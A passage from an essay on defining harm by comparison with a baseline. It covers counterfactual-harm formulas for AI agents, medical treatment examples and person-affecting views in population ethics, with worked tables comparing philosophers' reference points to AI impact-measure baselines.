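where λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 2 accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it brings at least three more units of expected benefit. The objective has the same shape as an impact penalty, and for a sequence of decisions Richens and colleagues compare each action with the default in the current state, much as the stepwise inaction baseline does.

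### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Half the patients with a certain disease die if they get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. In the model, the allergy is independent of whether the patient would have recovered unaided. Out of 1,000 patients:

| | Deaths among the 500 who would recover untreated | Deaths among the 500 who would die untreated | All deaths |
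|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Treatment 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is to give no treatment, then treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that looks only at recovery rates has no reason to prefer either. An agent with harm aversion λ scores treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no evidence for this, but it is plausible.

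Harm aversion doesn't reduce the number of survivors here because the recovery rates are equal. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 cured 90% of patients and killed 10%. Its expected harm would be 0.05, and an agent with λ above 2 would still choose treatment 1, even though 100 more patients per 1,000 would die. Someone who cares only about how many people survive would consider that choice a mistake.

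Risk aversion cannot replace the comparison. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by any factor up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to whatever she gets, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return minus a multiple of its variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, because that option is still penalized for the market risk Alice already took. If the multiple is large enough, the assistant cancels her investment. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone adds the $10 once λ exceeds about 12, because that option never leaves her worse off than the default. At lower values of λ, it multiplies her stake by 20.

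Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial results. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. In the model, a somewhat lower dose removes 90% of the harm and loses only 2% of the effect. These figures depend on the assumption that a patient's unexplained variation would have been the same at a dose of zero, and nobody observed which patients the drug had harmed.

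### What outcome statistics cannot show

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the average of a score *J(a, x, y)* that can depend on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, but not on what would have happened otherwise. Ordinary reward functions, including those learned from human feedback, are factual. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

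Their main theorem concerns distributional shift, here a change in how actions lead to outcomes. It assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that the person cares about outcomes to a modest degree, in the sense that there are a default and two other actions such that the best outcome of any one of the three is better than the worst outcome of any other. Under these assumptions, for every factual objective there is a shifted world in which maximizing it leads to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains in that world. Maximizing *V* never leads to a strictly harmful action for any λ above zero.

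An example with two drugs illustrates the idea of the proof. Half of all patients would survive untreated, and each drug kills 20% of patients. In two possible worlds, drug B kills patients at random, so its expected harm is 0.1. In the first world, drug A kills only patients who would have died anyway, so its harm is 0. In the second, it kills only patients who would have lived, so its harm is 0.2. The survival rates are identical in the two worlds, so *J* gives each drug the same score in both. If *J* ranks A above B, choosing by *J* does needless harm in the second world. If it ranks B above A, the needless harm occurs in the first. If it ranks them equally, it permits the more harmful choice in either world.

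The proof has the agent choose between options other than the plain default, a restriction the theorem needs but doesn't state. Without it, an objective that simply rewarded the default action would never be strictly harmful, because no action does harm compared with itself, though an agent that followed this objective would be useless. When *J* is the person's own utility, the agent can be strictly harmful only in an exact tie, since the definition of strict harm requires an alternative that is at least as good for her. The theorem proves that a harmful shift exists, but doesn't estimate how likely such shifts are or how much harm they would involve.

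The harm-averse agent does better in these worlds because Richens and colleagues assume that it knows the causal model, including which patients would have lived. Outcome data cannot supply this knowledge, so retraining on such data would not tell the agent which of the two worlds it was in. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. For treatments 1 and 2, the bound is the smaller of the share who would survive untreated (0.5) and the share who die when treated (0.2). The bound is therefore 0.2 for both treatments, and an agent relying on it could no longer tell them apart. The theorem does show that harm, as the comparative account defines it, is not a function of outcome statistics, but an agent given a counterfactual objective may still lack the knowledge to pursue it.

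### A second cause in waiting

Treatment 2 kills 200 patients in 1,000, but the formula counts only 100 of them as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other 100 anyway. Many people would say that a drug harms anyone it kills. The conflict is an instance of the problem of pre-emption, in which one cause does damage that a second cause would otherwise have done. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the simple comparative account the heart attack did not harm him.

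Beckers and colleagues avoid this conclusion with a broader notion of cause, on which an act can cause a death that would have happened anyway, and with a default utility, *d*, in place of a default action. On their definition, an act harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the outcome has a utility below *d*;
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

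Here "caused" has the meaning given in Halpern's earlier work, which allows some facts to be held as they actually were while the act changes. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

Richens and colleagues get the same result by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off overall than if Alice had done nothing. But if the comparison ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, the alternative is a world in which neither of them steals the clubs, so Alice has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can freely choose the paths can tailor the answer.

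Richens and colleagues think the freedom is necessary, and they have a good pair of cases for it. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot reach him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal model with different labels. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him, and many would deny that she harmed him by shooting him. Beckers and colleagues' definition has to treat the two alike. It calls both acts harmful but not "strictly" harmful, a term they reserve for cases where the alternative would not have turned out even worse. (Richens and colleagues use the same phrase for something else.)

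Holding facts fixed can also imply that someone did harm when they could not have changed the outcome. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer did not. The soldier would have died either way. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as harming him. Pre-emption is a serious problem for the simple comparative account, but both repairs still rely on a comparison and differ over how much of the actual world to carry into it.

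### Failing to benefit someone

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so an account that compares what happened with any available alternative counts Batman's decision as a harm, which seems wrong. Both definitions avoid this result through the default. Richens and colleagues make not giving the clubs the default action, and Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at having no clubs. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default could change and so could the verdict. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. Leaving a waiter no tip harms him in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Custom and entitlement support the same default in these cases, so the cases do not settle which of the two a default should follow.

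A default utility is a level of welfare, which causes trouble when something else has already moved the person above or below it. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same sum, so he ends up with $1. If the default is $1, nobody has harmed him, because he is not below it. Or suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default must be above his position after the robbery. But then Alice has harmed him too, by not giving him a present. With a default action, one can assess Alice and Eve separately.

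Using the default action as the baseline has a matching weakness. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the standard drug is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that one should then compare with no treatment. That works, but only because the person choosing the baseline already knew which answer they wanted.

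The two definitions also differ in which alternatives they consider. Beckers and colleagues compare an action with every alternative in the model. If the model includes both treatments from the earlier example, then for each treatment, 160 of the 200 patients who die would have survived under the other. With survival as the default utility and no variables between treatment and outcome, the two treatments therefore count as harming equal numbers of patients, and the definition misses the difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture.

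Adding an option can also change the verdict. A self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring Bob, its driver. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed him but did not strictly harm him. If it could also have alerted him, and he is right that he would have steered clear in that case, it strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues considered and rejected a definition of harm that drops the alternatives and keeps only the default utility, so that causing any outcome below a fixed level would count as harm. This definition would come close to a ranking of outcomes with a line drawn across it. For some diseases, the best possible surgery gives only temporary relief and leaves the patient below the default of being healthy. The definition would then imply that a successful operation had harmed her, which is absurd.

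### Cycles of treatments and the limits of trial data

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object that comparing treatments in pairs can produce an intransitive ranking. Their critique, *Counterfactual Harm*, has the same main title as the paper by Richens and colleagues. It gives a hypothetical example with three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

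| Option | Outcomes, with their ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

One rule for choosing treatments is to switch to a new one if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics give a better outcome than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. The trial data cannot narrow this range, because nobody observes the same patient under both options. Weak antibiotics give a better outcome than strong ones, also for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. A doctor who follows the rule at each step would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics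 and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients.

The cycle arises from counting patients while ignoring how much each one gains or loses, as Sawant and Stensrud explain. Richens and colleagues' formula includes these amounts and avoids the cycle. Suppose an agent switches only when the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm, measured from the patient's present treatment. Gains in expected utility add up over two switches, and the harm of going directly from the first treatment to the last cannot exceed the total harm of the two steps. So if both steps pass the test, the direct switch passes too. With the ranks above as utilities, no switch increases expected utility and every switch harms somebody, so an agent with λ above zero keeps whichever treatment the patient is already on, which means its choice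 depends on the baseline.

Sawant and Stensrud would instead call a treatment harmful if its average utility is lower than that of the existing standard of care. This definition needs only ordinary trial data and always gives a transitive ranking. The standard of care doesn't affect the order, because the same number is subtracted from every option. One drawback is that treatments 1 and 2 tie again. Another is that the ranking depends on the choice of utilities. On one scale that respects the six ranks, strong antibiotics come out best and no treatment worst, and on another the order is reversed.

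*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers penalties that depend on a patient's outcomes under all the available treatments, including those she did not get. When treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics, data can determine the average penalty if and only if the penalty is a sum of terms that each involve only one of those outcomes. For example, a hospital could penalize surgery on patients who would have recovered without it, because that requires only the recovery rate of similar untreated patients. With three or more options, such penalties generally have no equivalent based on actual outcomes alone, so some comparisons are both irreplaceable and measurable. Harm as Richens and colleagues define it is not measurable in this way, because it depends jointly on how a patient fared with surgery and how she would have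 fared without it, and no trial observes both.

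## The view that population changes are judged from where one starts

Judging harm by comparison is harder when the act is creating someone, because without the act that person would not exist to fare well or badly. Many people conclude that creating a happy person does her no favour, and that not creating her wrongs nobody. Broome (2005) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome calls it the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it. The intuition concerns only the new person's own welfare. Effects on other people, such as delighting her parents or using up scarce resources, still count as they normally would.

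The reasoning behind the slogan goes back to Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Critics of utilitarianism had objected that anyone who wants as much happiness as possible must want as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied that the utilitarian principle that everyone should be as happy as possible means that *if* a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. The principle does not specify how many people there should be.

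Narveson imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their happiness is about to rise greatly, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will go up, but no present Fervian will be any happier. The king has only changed the group he is averaging over. Narveson thinks people make the same mistake when they say that a happy birth increases the general happiness. Nobody's happiness has increased, not even the baby's, because "happier" compares two conditions and the baby has been in only one.

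J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of one million equally happy beings. Narveson calls this preference a matter of taste. He says we have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many promises as possible so that we can keep them. This argument won't persuade someone who shares Smart's preference, because it assumes that every moral reason concerns somebody who gains or loses.

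Narveson thought it wrong to have a child who would certainly be miserable. The duty not to inflict misery can be broken only if somebody suffers, so a couple break it if they knowingly have a miserable child, but not if they have no children. Philosophers call the resulting pair of claims the procreation asymmetry: there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) defends both claims.

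But the miserable child has no earlier condition to compare with either. In a later paper, *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson accepts this and no longer thinks that expecting a child to have a bad life is enough to rule out having it, except when a horrible disease would soon kill the child. He now relies mainly on the burdens that parents impose on others. He is also no longer quite neutral about creating happy people. He says that the existence of people leading good lives is a good thing and a reason to create them, though it does not benefit them and nobody has a duty to do it.

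In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader gives a different reason for sympathy with the slogan. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible, without caring whose it is, treats people as containers for it. Adding a happy person increases the total, but it is not better for anyone. Bader thinks we should want people to be happy because it is good for them, and this gives us no reason to want more people.

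### Alice in three worlds

A couple are deciding whether to have a daughter, Alice. They can bring about any of three futures, which differ only in what happens to her:

- World 1: Alice never exists.
- World 2: Alice exists and is slightly happy, with a welfare of 2.
- World 3: Alice exists and is very happy, with a welfare of 10.

The starting point is the world that will come about unless the couple change their plans. According to the intuition of neutrality, adding Alice to the plan or dropping her from it is worth 0. If she is going to exist in any case, making her happier by 8 is worth 8 and making her less happy by 8 is worth −8.

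| Starting point | Value of ending in world 1 | Value of ending in world 2 | Value of ending in world 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| World 3 | 0 | −8 | 0 |

Each row is a consistent ranking, but the rankings differ between rows. Worlds 2 and 3 tie if the couple start from world 1, but world 3 is better if they start from world 2 or world 3. The intuition's ordering therefore depends on the baseline, like the tenant's ranking of the two flats.

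No scores for the three worlds could produce this table. If each world had a score, the value of a move would be the difference between two scores, and a series of moves that ended where it began would add up to zero. But going from world 1 to world 2, then to world 3 and back to world 1 adds up to 0 + 8 + 0 = 8. The intuition applies to changes in a population rather than to populations themselves, and someone who follows it one move at a time can be led back to world 1 at a loss. A compromise that gives a tenth of the usual weight to the welfare of possible people has the same problem, since the moves are then worth 0.2, 8 and −1, which add up to 7.2.

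The sum treats "neutral" as "worth exactly zero". Bader proposes instead that existing and not existing cannot be compared in terms of what is good for a person. On his view, one can rank populations of the same size, even if they contain different people, but not populations of different sizes. World 3 is then better than world 2, while world 1 is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as either of them.

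This ranking needs no baseline and contains no cycle, but it leaves much unranked. Bader's rule gives the couple no reason to prefer world 1 to a world in which Alice is in agony. It also implies that a future in which everyone is in agony is no worse than one in which everyone flourishes, if one of the two contains an extra person.

### Deciding whose welfare counts

Philosophers who defend person-affecting views usually go beyond the plain intuition. They start with a rule about whose welfare counts, or what to compare it with, and use that rule to rank the options. These views fall into four main families. Where a view needs a welfare level for someone who does not exist, we set that level to 0.

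Presentists count only people who are alive at the time of the choice. Before Alice is conceived, they rank all three worlds equally. After she is born, her welfare counts in full, and moving from world 2 to world 3 is worth 8. World 1 is no longer possible by then. The nearest thing to it would be killing her, which presentists can oppose because she is now alive. Presentism is baseline-dependent because its ranking of worlds 2 and 3 changes when the population changes. It also gives the couple no reason, before conception, to avoid having a miserable child.

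Necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever is chosen. In practice these are nearly the same people presentists count, those who already exist, since one could usually prevent someone not yet born from ever existing. But suppose the last creature on Earth is about to die and can either wreck the planet or leave it pristine, and an alien who will be born far away in either case will later come to live here. Presentists don't mind if the creature wrecks the planet, because the alien does not exist yet, but necessitarians do, because the alien will exist whatever the creature chooses.

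When all three worlds are available, Alice might never exist, so necessitarians ignore her welfare and judge worlds 2 and 3 equally good. If world 1 is no longer available, she is certain to exist, so her welfare counts and world 3 is better by 8. Necessitarianism is therefore menu-dependent, because removing one option changes how it ranks the other two.

Actualists count everyone who exists at any time in the actual world, including people who do not exist yet. Who these people are depends on what the couple choose. If they choose world 1, Alice is never actual and nobody has a complaint. If they choose world 2, she is actual and could have been better off by 8, so they have chosen wrongly. If they choose world 3, she is actual and has the best life open to her. Actualists can therefore permit worlds 1 and 3 and forbid world 2. They can also forbid creating a miserable Alice, because creating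 her would make her actual and her misery would then count.

The difficulty for actualists is that the couple can't say which ranking applies until they have decided. If they choose world 1, all three worlds tie. If they choose world 2, the ranking is world 3, then world 2, then world 1. This is a kind of baseline dependence in which the choice determines the baseline.

The fourth family aims to minimise harm. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, takes each person's highest welfare in any of the available outcomes as her peak. The harm done by an option is the total amount by which the people who exist in that outcome fall below their peaks:

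$$H(W) = \sum_{i \in W} (\text{peak}_i - w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the welfare of person *i* in outcome *W*. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm. When all three worlds are available, Alice's peak is 10, so the harm is 8 in world 2 and 0 in worlds 1 and 3. If only worlds 1 and 2 are available, her peak is 2 and neither does any harm. World 2 is therefore as good a choice as world 1 unless world 3 is also available. Meacham's view is menu-dependent, but its verdicts don't depend on which world the couple start from.

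His rule implies the procreation asymmetry. Suppose an agent can create either nobody or two people, one with a welfare of 5 and the other −5. Not existing counts as 0, so if both are created, the second person falls 5 below her peak and the harm is 5. Creating nobody does no harm, so the agent should create nobody.

The asymmetry depends on counting shortfalls only for people who exist in the outcome. Alice misses out on a welfare of 10 in world 1, but Meacham doesn't count this because she doesn't exist there. If he did, world 1 would involve more harm than world 2, and the couple would have to create her. The restriction fits the view that only an existing person can complain, but someone who rejects that view will think it builds the conclusion into the formula.

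When every option contains the same people, Meacham's view ranks the options by total welfare. In another of his examples, two people can have 10 each, or one can have 15 and the other 0. Their peaks are 15 and 10, so the first option does a harm of 5 and the second a harm of 10. The first option also has the higher total, 20 against 15. The rankings always match in such cases because harm is the sum of the peaks minus total welfare, and the peaks are the same for every option. A new option can raise the peaks, but this adds the same harm to each existing option, so their order doesn't change. The menu affects the ranking only when the options contain different people.

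Meacham also needs a rule for who counts as the same person in different outcomes. If the happy child in world 3 is a different person from the child in world 2, neither child falls below her peak and both worlds are permissible. This is a version of the non-identity problem.

### How these views compare with AI baselines

The four families and the three AI baselines all specify a reference point. The philosophers did not have AI systems in mind, and the resemblance is only structural.

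| View | Reference | Kind of dependence | Closest AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive when the choice is made | Baseline | Starting state, reset before each choice |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist under every option | Menu | Inaction and stepwise inaction, in part |
| Actualism | People who exist in the world that results | Baseline, set by the choice | None |
| Harm minimisation | Each person's best available outcome | Menu | None |

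Presentists measure from the actual present, without asking what would have happened otherwise. This resembles the starting state baseline in a single choice, but the two become less alike over a series of choices, because the starting state stays fixed while presentists add people to the reference group as they are born.

Necessitarians, like designers who use an inaction baseline, want to know what will be true whatever the agent chooses. The designers check only the option of doing nothing, whereas necessitarians have to check every option. Necessitarians ask the question again at each choice, so the stepwise version of the inaction baseline is closer to their view. Under the stepwise baseline, a vase that the agent has already rescued is part of the reference point for its next action. Similarly, Alice counts for necessitarians once she is certain to exist.

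Harm minimisation has no such counterpart, because Meacham's peaks need not all occur in the same state of the world. In the two-person example, the peaks are 15 and 10, and no option produces both. His formula is more like the truncated difference in relative reachability, which also counts only losses.

The two fields also use the reference differently. In an impact measure, moving away from the baseline never improves the score. In the first three families, the reference mostly determines who counts, and making those people happier is always an improvement.

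### Betterness that depends on the comparison

The philosopher Larry Temkin gives a theoretical reason for accepting this dependence. Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, describes Temkin's contrast between two accounts of what makes an outcome good. On the internal aspects view, one can score an outcome on its own features, such as its total welfare and how equally people share it, and combine the scores into a single number. Each outcome then has a fixed place in a ranking, and betterness is transitive. On the essentially comparative view, some relevant considerations apply only when outcomes are compared, so how good an outcome is depends on the alternatives.

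Temkin's main example of a comparative consideration is what he calls the narrow person-affecting view. On this view, we should make people who exist independently of the choice as well off as possible, and ignore people whose existence depends on it, except to avoid harming them. A case originally from Derek Parfit shows what happens when we apply this view to outcomes two at a time. The numbers here are illustrative.

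| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | does not exist |
| B | does not exist | 10 | 6 |
| C | 6 | does not exist | 10 |

Only Tom exists in both A and C, and he is better off in A, so A is better than C. Only Harry exists in both C and B, and he is better off in C, so C is better than B. Only Dick exists in both B and A, and he is better off in B, so B is better than A. Temkin points out that this cycle disappears when we consider all three outcomes together, because each leaves one person 4 below the best he could have had, so they are equally good.

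Bosco thinks that the three outcomes are also equally good when compared in pairs. Each contains one person at 10 and one at 6, and from an impartial point of view it shouldn't matter which of them is Tom. This removes the cycle but doesn't help with Alice's case, since world 1 contains fewer people than worlds 2 and 3.

Bosco's other objection applies more widely. Suppose someone wants to know which of two objects has the greater volume but has no formula for volume. She can compare the edges of the bases for two square-based prisms of the same height, the weights for two objects of the same material, and the amount of water displaced for two waterproof objects. The test changes from pair to pair, but "has a greater volume than" remains transitive because every test measures volume. Similarly, different considerations can be relevant to different pairs of outcomes without making betterness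 intransitive. Temkin therefore needs the stronger claim that the pairwise comparisons are not all tests of one underlying quantity. The case of Tom, Dick and Harry supports this claim only for someone who already thinks it matters whether the same person is better off.

Frick explains the dependence in terms of reasons instead of comparisons. According to *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, he argues against the assumption that we should promote as much well-being as possible. On that assumption, there is no deep difference between making Alice happier and creating another happy person. Frick thinks this is backwards, because well-being matters only because people do. On his view, our reasons to care about Alice's welfare are conditional on her existing, just as our reasons to keep a promise are conditional on having made it.

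Frick has also defended the idea that betterness depends on context, so the ranking of two outcomes can change with the other options available. An analogy with promises suggests why. Someone who promised to repay a debt and repays half has done nothing wrong if half is all they can manage, but has let the lender down if they could have repaid it all. Similarly, world 2 would be acceptable if Alice's life there were the best the couple could give her, but unacceptable if they could just as easily have given her the life in world 3.

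The analogy with promises is weaker on the point it is supposed to explain. Few people think that more kept promises make the world better, which is why nobody feels obliged to make extra promises. But many people think that more good lives do make it better, and Narveson, who used the same analogy in 1967, now agrees with them. Anyone who holds that view needs a further argument for treating the two cases alike.

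### Ranking transitions instead of worlds

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, usually rank the states of the world that acts produce. In *Consequentialism in Transition*, Coons (2008) accepts that our judgements depend on where we start, and concludes that we should instead rank the transitions from the present state to the new one. Coons thinks transitions, rather than states, are good or bad in themselves.

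Suppose state A contains a very well-off population, and state B contains the same people plus a few more, all with a slightly lower quality of life than people have in A. If the world is in A, moving to B makes everyone in A worse off for the sake of people who would never have missed anything. If the world is in B, moving to A requires some people to die. Each state therefore seems better than the other to those who start in it. The transitions can still be ranked in a fixed order, in which staying in A and staying in B are both neutral, moving from A to B is somewhat bad, and moving from B to A is very bad.

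This order is the same wherever one starts, because the starting point is now part of what Coons ranks, just as a vase's history can be made part of the description of its shards. Coons argues that we already think this way about many goods, such as learning, achievement and getting what one deserves. These depend on what came before, so no state of the world could contain them by itself.

Coons uses the idea to resist a well-known argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The argument begins with two small steps that each look harmless or good. The first goes from A to A+, which adds some people with worse but still worthwhile lives and leaves everyone else as they were. The second goes from A+ to B, where the same people are equally well off and average welfare is higher. Coons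 points out that anyone who takes both steps has also gone from A to B, just as someone who drives from California to Kansas and then to Ohio has also gone from California to Ohio. If the two steps are worth 1 and 3, and going from A to B is worth −6, the total is −2, so it is better to stay in A.

Adding up transitions gives an odd result for Alice. Suppose the couple first plan to have her in world 2 and then move to world 3. With the values in the first table, the move to world 2 is worth 0, the move from there to world 3 is worth 8, and the overall move from world 1 to world 3 is worth 0, so the total is 8. If they go straight to world 3, the total is 0, though they end up with the same very happy daughter. Coons mentions the suspicion that, on his approach, adding people and then making them happy might be better than adding happy people, but he doesn't answer it. He doesn't offer a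 full set of values for transitions, so a better set might avoid the problem, but the plain intuition of neutrality doesn't provide one.

Coons also has to decide how far back a transition can begin and still count. Every new state completes a transition from, for example, the state of the world in 1000 BC. He is willing to count such transitions, since they will rarely have features that matter, but he allows that one could instead ignore any transition that began before the present. In that case, people who have reached A+ should go on to B, because the bad transition from A to B no longer counts. This resembles the change from the inaction baseline to the stepwise version, which leaves the agent's earlier actions out of the comparison.

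### Declining to rank possible people's interests

Critics often object that person-affecting views give unacceptable answers about what is best for people who might be created. *Population Ethics Without Axiology* replies that such views need not answer this question. The essay denies that there is a single correct axiology, or theory of what is valuable in itself, and treats ethics as being about people's interests and goals. This gives fairly clear guidance when the population is fixed. When a choice determines who will exist, we have to consider the points of view of both the people who exist or are sure to exist and the people who might exist, and there is no objective standard for combining them.

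The essay compares "doing the most altruistic thing" to "being physically fit". A sprinter and a marathon runner are both fit, and it would be pointless to insist that one of them has misunderstood the word. Similarly, one altruist may concentrate on existing people, while another gives equal weight to possible people who would be glad to be alive. The first still has to show minimal consideration for the people she creates, but she doesn't need a complete theory of what would be best for them.

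Minimal consideration would presumably rule out Alice's parents choosing world 2 when world 3 requires no greater sacrifice from them. They could then choose either world 1 or world 3 without having to claim that the two are equally good. Actualists and harm minimisers permit the same two worlds, but they need a formal rule to reach that conclusion.

This defence makes the person-affecting view less ambitious, because a gap in a theory is less of a problem if the theory was never meant to cover that ground. But the essay treats opposing views as equally defensible, including the views that more happy people would be better and that it would be best to create nobody. An altruist who adopts this defence can still put existing people first, but she can no longer say that those who disagree are mistaken.

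## The view that outcomes should be ranked without a baseline

Many philosophers want population ethics to provide a theory that ranks possible futures in a single order, whichever future people start from. Such a theory is called a population axiology. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, defines it as a ranking of states of affairs from worse to better that covers states with different numbers of people. Each state includes the whole history of the world, so its population is everyone who ever lives. Greaves thinks that any plausible moral theory must include such a ranking, even if the theory sometimes allows or requires people to do less than the best.

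On the total view, the value of a population *X* is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, each person adds only the amount by which their welfare exceeds a fixed level α, which is above zero:

$$V_{\text{total}}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} w_i \qquad\qquad V_{\text{critical}}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} (w_i - \alpha)$$

Here $w_i$ is the lifetime welfare of person *i*, and a life above 0 is worth living. Applied to Alice's three worlds, leaving out everyone whose welfare stays the same, the formulas give:

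| World | Alice's welfare | Total view | Critical-level view, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not exist | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The two views disagree about whether world 2 is better than world 1, but both give every world a score, so nobody who follows either view can be led from world 1 to 2 to 3 and back at a loss. Both views give up the intuition of neutrality. On the total view, Alice's parents have some reason to create her even in world 2. On the critical-level view, creating her there makes the world worse, although her life is worth living and nobody else is affected.

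### Futures that seem better from anywhere

One argument for a single ranking relies on examples in which one future is plainly better but a view with a reference point fails to rank it higher. Greaves gives an example for each way of deciding whose welfare counts.

Suppose two possible future populations are the same size, and everyone in one lives in bliss while everyone in the other lives in hell. None of these people is alive yet, so presentists have to call the two futures equally good. Now suppose that the lives in the second future are mediocre but worth living, and that the two futures contain different people. If the mediocre future is the one that will actually happen, actualists count only the people in it. Those people have some welfare in that future and none in the other, so actualists rank the mediocre future above the blissful one. If the blissful future is the one that will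 actually happen, they rank it higher.

A problem for necessitarians is that adding a third option can reverse their ranking of the first two. Suppose Xavier has a welfare of 10 in outcome A and 11 in outcome B, while Yara has 100 in A and 1 in B. If these are the only options, both people exist whatever happens, and A is much better. But if there is also an outcome C in which Yara never exists, necessitarians ignore her welfare and rank B above A, because Xavier is better off by 1 in B.

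Greaves concludes that an adequate theory must account for the unchanging fact that the blissful future is better. These cases are persuasive, but they count against particular rules about whose welfare matters and do not refute other person-affecting views.

### Francis's three populations

The philosopher Tomi Francis has a broader argument against neutrality that doesn't start by assuming that more happiness makes the world better. In the example, a hundred people already exist and ten billion others might come to exist.

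| Outcome | Welfare of each of the hundred | Welfare of each of the ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | do not exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B is better than A, because it is better for all the existing people and the added people have good lives. C is better than B, because a hundred people lose 1 each while ten billion gain 59 each. By transitivity, C is better than A. C differs from A only in containing ten billion more happy people, so adding them is an improvement.

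The last step requires transitivity and requires the ranking of A and B to stay the same when C is available. Someone who accepts a menu-dependent ordering can deny the second requirement. Meacham's harm formula shows how, if the same ten billion people exist in B and C. When only A and B are available, the hundred each fall 1 short of their peak in A, so the harm in A is 100 and the harm in B is zero. When C is also available, the ten billion each fall 59 short of their peak in B, so the harm in B is 590 billion. The harm in A and in C is 100 each, so they tie, as neutrality requires.

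According to this reply, B is a worse choice than A because of what it does to ten billion people who would have good lives in B and no lives in A. In B, they would be as well off as everyone else. B "harms" them only in the sense that someone who gives a stranger £10 harms him if she could have given him £11. Most people wouldn't use the word that way, and it is hard to see why such harm should outweigh a gain to everyone who already exists.

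### Amy, Bobby and the non-identity problem

Suppose we can create either Amy, with a welfare of 1, or Bobby, with a welfare of 100. Defenders of person-affecting views often hold that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, and that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. If both claims are true, creating Bobby is no better than creating Amy, because it isn't better for anyone. This is the non-identity problem, and the same reasoning applies whenever a choice affects both who will exist and how well they will live.

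Some philosophers accept the result, and others have developed person-affecting views that avoid it. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that both groups face difficulties. The argument is about what we may do, so it doesn't depend on any ranking of outcomes or on betterness being transitive. It is directed at any view on which, other things being equal, we are allowed but not required to create people with good lives. "Narrow" versions of such views permit creating Amy instead of Bobby, while "wide" versions require creating Bobby.

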